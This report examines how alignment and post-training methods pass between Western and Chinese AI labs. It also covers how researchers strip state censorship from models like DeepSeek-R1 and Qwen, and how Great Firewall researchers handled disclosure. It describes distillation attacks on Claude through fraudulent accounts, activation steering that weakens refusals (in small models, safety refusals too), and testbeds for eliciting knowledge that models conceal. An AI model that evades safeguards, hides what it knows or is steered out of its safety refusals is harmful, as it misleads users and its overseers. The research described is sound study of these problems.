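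Compiling the People's Daily corpus requires an archive and people who know what the Party considers safe. A newspaper can do this without any alignment research, although a company might later use published methods to train on the text.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it to answer questions and help with intelligence work, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue that they supplied themselves. Fine-tuning is a published technique, so ChatBIT drew on published post-training work in a broad sense, but the main thing it took from abroad was Llama's weights.

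In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on the code of a social media surveillance tool. The tool was apparently meant to report to the Chinese authorities on protests in Western countries, and it seemed to run on a version of Llama. The open weights were useful here too, but nothing in the case suggests that a particular piece of alignment research helped. Neither ChatBIT nor the surveillance tool was a propaganda chatbot for the public.

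*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built their models on Llama and its architecture. They soon had strong models of their own, and by late 2025 developers around the world were using Chinese open-weight models. Withholding Llama in 2023 would therefore have hindered Chinese developers much more than withholding it now. A ministry in a third country could also use a Chinese model instead of Llama. That model might already refuse to criticise Beijing, but the ministry would still have to write the answers about its own government.

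## Which way do alignment techniques travel between Western and Chinese researchers?

Until about 2023, alignment methods mostly went from Western researchers to Chinese censors, as critics of open publication tend to assume. Since then, Chinese groups have published their own methods, datasets and software, and Western laboratories have adopted several of them.

### RLHF and DPO reach China

The modern form of RLHF dates from June 2017, when researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London taught simulated robots to move by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. OpenAI tried the method on language models in 2019, and in March 2022 it published how it had trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then building a reward model, then reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm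 OpenAI had published in 2017. Alibaba's September 2023 report on its first Qwen models describes the same sequence.

Alibaba probably did not need those 18 months to understand the recipe. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 seems to have mattered more, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden that success while selling the product. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular.

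DPO reached China faster. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in May 2023, and DeepSeek reported using it in January 2024, in its first paper on its general chatbots. This is a clear case of a Chinese company benefiting from a Western publication. The benefit may have been modest, because DeepSeek could have used PPO, as Alibaba had, though that would have taken more computing and engineering.

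### DeepSeek's own method

A month later DeepSeek published a paper on training models to do mathematics. The paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that removes one of PPO's most computationally demanding parts.

PPO trains a second network, called the value network, to predict how high the model's answer will score. Answers that beat the prediction become more likely and the rest become less likely. The value network is often as large as the model itself, so it takes up a lot of memory. GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

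advantage = (score of the answer − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program scores the two correct answers 1 and the other six 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

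A censor could use this formula, like the reward model's, by having a classifier give 1 to answers a ministry finds acceptable. Researchers can also use it for ordinary alignment. *Euston* (2026) describes using GRPO to make a DeepSeek model less likely to go along with false mathematical claims. The model was trained on 3,026 pairs of statements, each containing one true and one false statement, and scored 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

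GRPO became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The French company Mistral used a modified version for its Magistral models that June, and the American institute Ai2 used another for Olmo 3 in November. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a "cornerstone" of reasoning training and proves that, with enough data, it does as well as a similar algorithm with access to a value function. This may explain why laboratories lost so little by dropping the value network.

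Other Asian groups soon improved GRPO. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore found biases in the original formula, and ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a revision, DAPO, in March 2025. Among other changes, DAPO gave every token equal weight, whereas DeepSeek had given every answer equal weight. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries now weight tokens equally, including Hugging Face's TRL. Western engineers who run GRPO today are therefore probably using DeepSeek's algorithm with a correction from ByteDance.

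DeepSeek developed GRPO by modifying OpenAI's algorithm PPO, so the method is not purely Chinese. But DeepSeek might have arrived at it without PPO. Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere published a similar method in the same month as GRPO, which also compares each answer with the average of the others. They started from REINFORCE, an algorithm that the American computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992.

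### Peking University's datasets and the Chinese libraries

In July 2023 a Peking University group released BeaverTails, a preference dataset with more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled for safety and about 360,000 comparisons between answers. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, whereas earlier datasets often combined them. Many of the questions came from a collection of hostile prompts that Anthropic had published, and the answers came from Alpaca, a Stanford model built on Meta's Llama. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since used BeaverTails to study how further training undoes a model's safety.

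One of the dataset's 14 categories of harm is "controversial topics, politics", which sounds useful to a censor. But the questions are in English and mostly concern what Western researchers consider harmful, so the dataset does not provide the answers the Party wants.

The same group published Safe RLHF in October 2023. It trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then looks for the most helpful model whose average harm stays below a limit. In simplified form, the training maximises

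helpfulness − λ × harm

where λ rises while the answers are too harmful and falls when they are within the limit. The developer no longer has to guess how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In the group's tests, three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful answers from 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

This method may suit a Chinese company better than the others discussed so far. The regulator wants a chatbot that answers ordinary questions and keeps forbidden content below a threshold, and a company could express both requirements by redefining harm as forbidden content. It is unclear whether any company has done this. One that did would be using a method developed at Peking University, though the method built on Western work.

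Chinese developers also made three of the best-known training libraries. The table lists the users named on the projects' own pages, so an entry may mean only that one team in a large company tried the software.

| Library | Makers | First paper | Users named by the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Factory | Researchers at Beihang University and Peking University | March 2024 | Amazon, Nvidia, Alibaba Cloud |
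| OpenRLHF | An open-source team with members from ByteDance and NetEase | May 2024 | Google, Tencent, Alibaba, Ai2 |
| verl | ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong | September 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen team, UC Berkeley, Amazon |

Researchers still use verl. Two recent papers, *Euston* and *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), describe training with it. *SHAPE of Thinking* reports a GRPO run on Qwen models that took about three hours on two Nvidia chips. These libraries in turn depend on American software. OpenRLHF, for instance, uses Microsoft's DeepSpeed and two programs from Berkeley, Ray and vLLM. If American researchers stopped releasing such software now, Chinese engineers would still have their existing copies.

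### What citations, downloads and careers can show

Citation counts cannot show how much a paper mattered to the people who cited it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites both DeepSeek papers, the Singaporean critique and Williams's 1992 article. Each counts as one citation, although GRPO is the paper's subject and the others matter to it in different ways.

Co-authorship is also hard to interpret. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, a widely read paper that Jiaming Ji and colleagues published in October 2023, came mainly from Peking University but had co-authors at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. It surveys mostly Western research for readers everywhere, and its author list doesn't show who taught whom.

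Download counts suggest that open weights now flow mostly the other way. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., November 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year, slightly more than American models. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. They also track only finished models, which people can use without learning how the models were trained.

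Career histories better indicate the knowledge researchers take with them when they move. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers behind five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek evidently did not depend on hiring people from American laboratories. Its home-trained staff may have relied more on published papers as a result, but career histories cannot show whether they did.

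### Learning from models and colleagues

A company can also learn from a Western model without reading how its developer trained it. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large Qwen model.

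Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the case most relevant to censorship. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek conducted just over 150,000 of these, and in some it asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers.

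If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek got an American chatbot to do some of the political writing, the costly part that published alignment research does not supply. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, because it competes with these companies and favours export controls. It does not say how many of the requests were political. Just Security reports that OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected later accusations against Moonshot and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

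Sources also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data.

*Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert's May 2026 account in Interconnects of visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, supports the second view. Lambert describes the laboratories as ideal "fast-followers", with plenty of people who are good at solving a problem once someone has shown it can be solved. Many core contributors are students, who absorb new literature quickly, and researchers often move between companies. The laboratories make much of their own training material because they consider Chinese suppliers' products poor. Lambert also found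 that most developers used Claude to write software, although Anthropic does not offer it in China.

These habits suggest that publication helps Chinese laboratories, perhaps more than it helps laboratories that prefer to work out their own ideas. But much of the research that Chinese laboratories read is itself Chinese. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) points out that most of the computing behind a leading model goes into research rather than the final training run. Chinese companies that publish for one another may therefore save a lot of money. Willison (2025) quotes a comment by Lambert that some of these companies started building general models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open models within about six months.

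China Chatbot, reporting on the same trip, describes a researcher who took cues on the safety of AI agents from METR, an American evaluation group. It also notes that models from Moonshot and Z.ai discussed China's human rights record more willingly than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Published methods cannot explain this difference, since all four companies can read the same papers. The newsletter tentatively attributes it to company culture. Alibaba is large and bureaucratic, and DeepSeek's models became visibly more guarded after China's leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted them.

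### What could the West still withhold?

OpenAI has already tried keeping one important method secret. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It announced the results but withheld the details of the training and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model in November. In January 2025 it published R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

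After o1's release, secrecy delayed DeepSeek by at most four months. The case is an imperfect guide to alignment methods, because R1 was an advance in reasoning, where a program can check the answers, and political loyalty is harder to check. DeepSeek also already had GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and OpenAI had said publicly that reinforcement learning was the key. A less capable company would have taken longer. Still, a laboratory with a better way to control its models would give away the same kind of hint unless it hid its success as well as its method.

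Restrictions on model outputs and chips seem to cause longer delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Z.AI's next flagship model is late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. These delays affect very large new models. Making an existing chatbot more obedient takes far less computing and may not require outputs from American models.

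AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls, covering 23 AI technologies. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) lists the thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what the state calls "core data". According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and can keep releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

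The draft rules exempt technology that is already public through academic papers or open-source releases, and they simplify licensing for new open-source releases. Public consultation closed on 15 November. If the final rules keep these provisions, foreigners will still be able to use GRPO, Safe RLHF and verl.

Western researchers therefore have few widely used methods left to withhold from China. They could withhold new ones, and the most valuable to a censor would be a reliable way to make trained behaviour carry over to unfamiliar questions, which Anthropic still lacks. Judging by o1, withholding new methods might delay DeepSeek or Alibaba by some months, and a country with few researchers of its own by longer. The delay would last only until a Chinese laboratory found an equivalent and published it, and Chinese laboratories have usually published their methods.

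## Can published research remove state censorship from a model?

Dissidents, academics and foreign companies can read the same papers as a censor, and some of them have made Chinese models discuss forbidden subjects. Defenders of openness can therefore argue that publication also helps the censor's opponents. This argument depends on open weights, because only someone who has a model's parameters can retrain it or interfere with its internal workings. It also depends on what information the model contains. If training has only taught a model not to discuss the killings of June 1989, the facts are still in its parameters, and somebody may be able to extract them.

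### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American AI search company Perplexity released in early 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used ordinary post-training on 40,000 multilingual prompts about them to get the model to answer questions DeepSeek had trained it to avoid. Perplexity then had people and language models judge how evasive the new model was on more than 1,000 test questions. The company says the model is fully uncensored and as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

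In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 censored when they ran the model without DeepSeek's filters. They took the subjects from articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and dropped any prompt that at least one of three other models classified as unsafe. Fewer than 3 per cent of R1's censored replies were open refusals, and the rest were stock statements of the official position.

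R1 1776 did not refuse any of the 10,030 prompts or answer any with a stock statement, but some of its answers were false. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by getting round its censorship. One OpenAI model rated the original's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and another did so in 62.5 per cent. One of R1 1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a democratic manifesto that he had signed but not helped to write.

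The size of this gap is uncertain because Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776 with their own technique and used language models as judges. They also did not count the wrong answers. Still, a model trained to answer every political question will probably answer some that its training data barely covered.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a program that searches for subjects a model refuses. They then compressed the model by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory. The compressed model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed model did not refuse. Rounding the parameters could not have taught the model anything about Chinese politics, so the censorship must have survived the retraining in some weakened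 form.

This affected users, because Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one on its commercial service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed the mistake to Rager and colleagues, and the company had fixed it by 8 April 2025.

Microsoft used published alignment data to train its own version of R1. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the training data included 110,000 safety examples from the open recipe Tülu 3 and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft had prepared on subjects with reported bias. R1 wrote the answers for both sets. Microsoft reports that the new model responded to most of the questions R1 had blocked and did better than R1 1776. The Tülu examples probably contributed little to this, since they were meant to improve how the model handled harmful requests.

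### A pattern that accompanies refusal

Researchers can also reduce refusals without retraining the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The activations for prompts that the model refuses differ on average from those for prompts that it answers, and the difference often forms a recognisable pattern. Researchers can weaken this pattern while the model runs to make refusals rarer, or strengthen it to make them more common. This technique is called steering.

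Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tried it on eight open models from American and Chinese companies. Weakening the pattern reduced Gemma 7B's refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests from 94 per cent to 2. Strengthening it made the same Google model refuse almost every harmless request.

Cyberey and Evans then studied political censorship in three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. They skipped it for 60 to 75 per cent of 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to, compared with 5 per cent or less of harmful requests. The two researchers call this "thought suppression". In more than half of these cases the model still answered, often following the government's line.

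Cyberey and Evans found a second pattern in the activations that appeared when a model skipped its reasoning. When they weakened this pattern in one of the models, it reasoned again and could explain why the Tiananmen Square killings are a taboo subject in China. They give examples of this but no overall success rate for the political prompts.

In one example, a model asked about Taiwan's independence at first repeated the official One China principle. With moderate steering it described the matter as complex, and with stronger steering it described Taiwan as an independent nation. The researcher chooses how strongly to steer, so there is no reason to treat the last answer as the model's uncensored opinion.

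### Do general ability and safety refusals survive?

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus of Multiverse Computing measured the side effects more thoroughly in *Refusal Steering* (2025). They applied a refined form of steering to three Qwen models. For the political test, they used 340 prompts about China and also counted deflections and government talking points as refusals. For the safety test, they used 100 harmful requests that any model should decline.

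The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Qwen model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.4 | 23.8 | 99 | 99 |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81.5 | 34.7 | 98 | 78 |
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 89.1 | 32.7 | 99 | 55 |

The largest model kept its safety refusals and most of its general ability. Its scores for school mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. It lost about 2 points in programming, 3 in philosophy and 9 in engineering, where its score fell from 76.9 to 67.7. García-Ferrero and colleagues do not explain the loss in engineering.

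The largest model kept all of its safety refusals with only one of the eight combinations of method and data. With the other seven, it refused between 81 and 92 per cent of the harmful requests. A careful team can apparently remove political refusals without affecting safety refusals, but a hurried team might not.

Both small models became noticeably less safe. García-Ferrero and colleagues think large models represent different kinds of refusal separately, while small models combine them. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared the patterns for political and harmful prompts in five fairly small models and found them almost unrelated in four, including an 8-billion-parameter Qwen.

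Some of the lost political refusals were probably reasonable. The 340 prompts include incitement to insurrection, and García-Ferrero and colleagues thought a model should refuse 30 to 40 per cent of them. The largest model ended up refusing fewer than that. Naseh and colleagues found that an OpenAI model refused about 83 per cent of what appears to be the same public collection of prompts. The 92 per cent figure therefore overstates how much censorship there was to remove.

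### Are the new answers true?

García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals but did not check whether the steered models' answers were correct. Frank removed the political pattern from four models, checked their answers, and reports that three of the models then gave accurate ones. In those three, however, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasions fell from six to four. One of the three was a Microsoft model that had little Chinese censorship to begin with.

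The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false answers. Asked about Tiananmen Square, it described Pearl Harbor, and it replaced the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's short-lived invitation to criticise the Party, with the battle of Waterloo. It named the wrong event in 39 per cent of its answers and was accurate in 1 per cent. Frank concludes that this model's pattern for political sensitivity is entangled with its factual knowledge, so removing the pattern damages the knowledge. García-Ferrero and colleagues could have missed similar errors in the Qwen models they steered.

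Censorship is also difficult to remove from models that slant their answers, because there may be no refusal to remove. Frank asked successive generations of small Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had another language model score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points).

| Model | Released | Questions refused, of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
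| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.0 |

The numbers are small, and Frank found that language models detect political evasion two to three times as often as human judges do. But the newest model evidently answers nearly everything and still follows the Party line, so a technique that only suppresses refusals would have almost no effect on it.

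### Censored models as a test of hidden knowledge

Some safety researchers have worked directly on the false answers, for reasons that have little to do with China. They want to detect when an AI system is concealing something, and to test their methods they need a model that knows the truth but does not tell it. Earlier studies deliberately trained models to lie, which may make the lies unrealistically easy to find. Chinese companies have trained models to conceal real facts and published the weights, so researchers can test their methods on those models instead.

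Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 questions on 12 censored subjects and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They chose questions that a Qwen model usually answered falsely but sometimes got right, and avoided ones that it always refused. For example, when asked what has happened to Uyghur cultural traditions in Xinjiang, the model usually replied that the government has always protected them, but occasionally it described the restrictions on them.

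Over ten attempts at each question, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters correctly mentioned 26 per cent of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, and the figure rose to 73 per cent. Since the training contained none of the facts, they must already have been stored in the model. The increase is much stronger evidence of concealed knowledge than a few successful examples.

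Even training on ordinary conversations made the models somewhat more truthful, which suggests that the censorship was fairly shallow. Simpler techniques that changed only the prompt also worked on three much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, all of which had initially scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. None of the techniques eliminated the falsehoods.

The censored models were also good at recognising their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model. Chinese censorship has unintentionally helped this branch of research. If the result holds for other kinds of deception, safety researchers could check a model's statements without already knowing the truth.

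A researcher may not know in advance which subjects a model censors. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal features of an Alibaba model and a Meta model without specifying what to look for. In the Alibaba model they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and adjusting it increased or decreased censorship. The Meta model had a feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is superior to other countries. In artificial tests, their method found more of the real differences than older methods did but also raised more false alarms. It could help expose political slant in a new model from any country before anyone has written test questions.

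### Who benefits from removal?

None of this helps people who use DeepSeek's app, because the company controls both the model and the external filters around it. Naseh and colleagues tested one of Alibaba's reasoning models on their own computers and on Alibaba's website. The model clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts on their computers, but it was much stricter on the website. Removing those 13 refusals would make no difference to the website's users.

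*Relative Bias* (2025) compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with a copy hosted by Amazon, using 100 questions about China. DeepSeek's service gave more biased answers than other companies' models on all ten subjects, while Amazon's copy did not stand out from them. Naseh and colleagues showed that the R1 weights contain censorship, so these questions may have been too mild to trigger it. The result still suggests that a foreign user can avoid some of the censorship by choosing another host.

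People in China have fewer options. A company could hardly offer R1 1776 to the public there, since the model would fail the regulator's refusal test. Someone could run it privately, but the full model has 671 billion parameters and needs about 1.3 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer has. However, the small models lost their safety refusals or invented events after steering, although Casademunt and colleagues had more success with theirs. China also blocks Hugging Face, so a private user would have to get around the firewall or get a copy from someone else.

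Hugging Face has recorded about 57,000 downloads of R1 1776 in one month. It does not say where the downloaders were, but most were probably outside China. People outside China could already read about Tiananmen Square on Wikipedia, whereas the people the state is hiding this from mostly cannot use the model. This weakens the reply considerably, because a method that helped a censor would harm people inside the country, while a method for removing censorship mainly helps people elsewhere.

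Removing censorship still has some benefit abroad. Otherwise, people who use foreign products built on Chinese models might receive Beijing's version of events without knowing it. Companies that want a cheap, capable model without its political slant have a commercial reason to pay for the removal, as Perplexity and Microsoft did.

### Facts that the model never learned

Steering can only bring out information a model already contains. If a developer removed every account of an event from the pre-training data, weakening the model's refusals would produce either no answer or a made-up one.

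Chinese developers do not seem to have filtered censored subjects out of their training data. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that Qwen still contained a great deal of information about subjects it nearly always refused to discuss, including several points of view on them. A state could respond to research on removing censorship by demanding stricter filtering, though Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has already asked for looser rules on training data.

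### The same research in other hands

Cyberey and Evans took the steering technique that made Gemma discuss harmful subjects and adapted it for political ones. They acknowledge that a dissident could use their work to read censored information and that a criminal could use it to write fraudulent emails. García-Ferrero and colleagues defend publication by arguing that it gives little uplift, because methods for disabling safety training, and models without it, were already public. Alignment researchers can make the same argument when critics accuse them of helping censors.

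Anyone who discounts the harms of publishing research because the methods were already known should discount the benefits for the same reason. Perplexity made R1 1776 by retraining DeepSeek's R1 with a standard method that its engineers would have known anyway, so no single paper contributed much to it. It also depended on DeepSeek's open weights. Research on steering and hidden knowledge is more likely to have added something, although so far the results are mostly experiments.

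Censors can also learn from this research. García-Ferrero and colleagues ran their method in reverse and raised one model's refusals of questions about world politics from 25 to 72 per cent, with only a modest increase on other subjects. When they tried for 100 per cent, the model refused most ordinary requests too. Naseh and colleagues studied how censorship passes from R1 to a model trained on its answers. Ten censored examples about Taiwan produced a censorship rate of 82 per cent, which rose to 98.5 per cent when all ten were the same refusal. The training also spread censorship to subjects the examples did not mention.

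A developer could also train a model to resist the published tests. Rager and colleagues accept this risk because they think public awareness matters more. Cyberey and Evans add that companies and governments should not be the only ones with this knowledge. Their argument is fairly strong for models with open weights. A government that controls a developer can order it to retrain a model with or without a paper on steering. Outsiders who want to find out what the training did rely much more on published research.

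## What happened when internet censorship researchers published work that censors could read?

People who study national firewalls have faced a dilemma about publishing for about two decades. A paper that explains how a firewall recognises forbidden traffic helps programmers build tools to get past it, but the firewall's operators can also read it to learn what outsiders have understood and where the weaknesses are. In several cases, researchers recorded whom they told, when they published and what the firewall did afterwards. The best documented of these concern China's Great Firewall.

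### Tor, Shadowsocks and an idea the censor later used

Tor is free software that hides which sites a person visits by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers. Where a government blocks the publicly listed servers, people use unlisted ones called bridges. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers showed in 2012 how China's firewall found these bridges. The firewall recognised an unusual list of encryption options in Tor's opening message, then sent its own messages to the suspected server to see how the server answered. In 2015 Ensafi and colleagues analysed these probes in detail and found that the firewall was using them against other tools too.

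The censors learned little from this work because they already knew how their own system operated. Developers of circumvention tools learned much more, and they redesigned their servers to avoid giving revealing responses to the censors' probes. From September 2020 until November 2021, three popular tools, Shadowsocks, Outline and V2Ray, worked in China.

Other research may have been more useful to the censor. Tools such as Shadowsocks encrypt everything from the first byte, so their traffic looks random. In 2015 Wang and colleagues showed that a program could recognise such traffic by the length of the first packet and its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its bytes are. A programmer released a similar demonstration against Shadowsocks in 2017. By May 2019 the firewall was using these two features to select servers to probe.

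Of these cases, this one comes closest to a published method appearing in the censor's own system. But the sequence doesn't prove that the firewall's engineers got the idea from the paper. Randomness is the most obvious feature of random-looking traffic, so they could have thought of measuring it themselves.

### Sixteen months of crude blocking

On 6 November 2021, two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, China's firewall began blocking random-looking traffic without first probing the server. Wu and colleagues worked out the rules by sending test messages between rented servers in China and the United States. The firewall let through anything that looked ordinary, such as readable text or the start of a normal web connection, and blocked some of the rest. One rule was based on the average number of ones among the eight bits in each byte. Random data averages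 about four, so the firewall treated averages near four as suspicious. The opening message from Google's Chrome browser averaged only 1.56.

The team described the new blocking publicly after ten days. On 13 January 2022 it privately sent tool developers a way around the rules that needed only small changes, and three of them had added it by the next day. In October the team released a modified version of Shadowsocks with a second solution. The conference paper followed in August 2023.

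The operators had plenty of time to respond, and anyone can read the source code of several of these tools. Yet when the team repeated its tests in February 2023, the rules were the same and the solutions still worked. One service provider reported that it had been completely blocked in Iran but reached 850,000 daily users there after adopting one of the solutions. According to later slides by Wu and colleagues, the blocking in China stopped on 15 March 2023, two days after the end of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. The timing suggests that the political calendar had more to do with the change than anything the researchers did.

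The firewall's operators may also have left known gaps open because stricter rules would have blocked more ordinary traffic. Wu and colleagues estimated that the existing rules would wrongly block about 0.6 per cent of ordinary connections if the firewall applied them everywhere. If one connection in a thousand came from a circumvention tool (an invented share), then among a million connections the rules would block about 6,000 ordinary ones and at most 1,000 from circumvention tools. The operators limited the damage by applying the rules only to the addresses of certain foreign data centres and blocking only about a quarter of the matching connections there.

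### A fault that exposed users

The firewall also sends back a false address when a computer looks up a banned site. *Wallbleed* (Fan, Sippe and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in some of the machines that do this. Certain malformed requests made them include up to 125 bytes of their own memory in the reply, and this memory held fragments of other people's internet traffic. According to the conference talk *A Tale of Two Leaks*, the researchers collected five billion replies over two years. These included more than 2 million cookies, which websites use to recognise visitors, and nearly 27,000 fragments of web addresses that contained passwords.

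Fan and colleagues began measuring the fault in October 2021 but delayed reporting it because they wanted to learn as much as possible about the firewall first. They planned to tell CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, later. The firewall's operators repaired the fault before the researchers reported it, partially in autumn 2023 and fully on 28 March 2024. Two other researchers had discovered the fault independently in 2023, but how the operators learned of it is unclear. The paper appeared in February 2025, eleven months after the full repair, so it cannot have helped the operators fix the fault.

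The researchers decided to report the fault because repairing it would protect users without making the censorship more effective. They would have felt no obligation to report a fault that only made the firewall miss some forbidden traffic. This distinction is sensible, but the two-year delay is harder to defend, because anyone else who found the fault during that time could have collected the same passwords.

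Publicity about an earlier fault had not made the firewall's engineers much more careful. In 2010 a programmer known as klzgrad posted a one-line script that also made the firewall reveal its memory. The operators eventually fixed that fault, but the firewall later had a very similar one.

### Telling the censor about one fault and not the other

QUIC is a newer way of carrying web traffic, and by one estimate over 30 per cent of web requests used it in 2024. It encrypts even the first packet, but any machine along the route can work out the key. In April 2024 the firewall began decrypting these first packets to read the name of the requested site. If the site was on its blocklist, the firewall dropped the user's further traffic to that server for three minutes.

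*Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in the new system. An attacker could forge traffic to make the firewall cut the connection between an innocent computer in China and a server abroad. The researchers tried this only on their own machines, and it seriously disrupted traffic from 17 of 32 locations around the world. Decryption also takes a lot of computing, so the firewall missed many forbidden connections when traffic was heavy.

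On 22 January 2025, Zohaib and colleagues reported the attack on users to CNCERT and to Fang Binxing, often described as the father of the Great Firewall. They wrote in English and Chinese and recommended removing the filter altogether. Nobody replied, but over the next month their private English web page had 37 visits and their Chinese one had none. On 13 March, traffic from outside China stopped triggering the filter, which prevented attacks launched from abroad but not those from within the country.

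The report may have prompted this change. A similar change followed the public disclosure of another filter in 2020. But incoming traffic had stopped triggering the QUIC filter at some of the team's test points in September 2024, four months before the report, so the operators may have been making the change anyway.

Before publishing the overloading fault in August 2025, the researchers disclosed it to developers of circumvention tools, but not to the censor. They also gave the developers several ways around the filter, and four popular tools had adopted one of these by early June. Chrome and Firefox had separately changed how they open QUIC connections, for reasons unrelated to China, and the filter could not read the new packets properly. Some of the benefit to users would therefore have come without the research.

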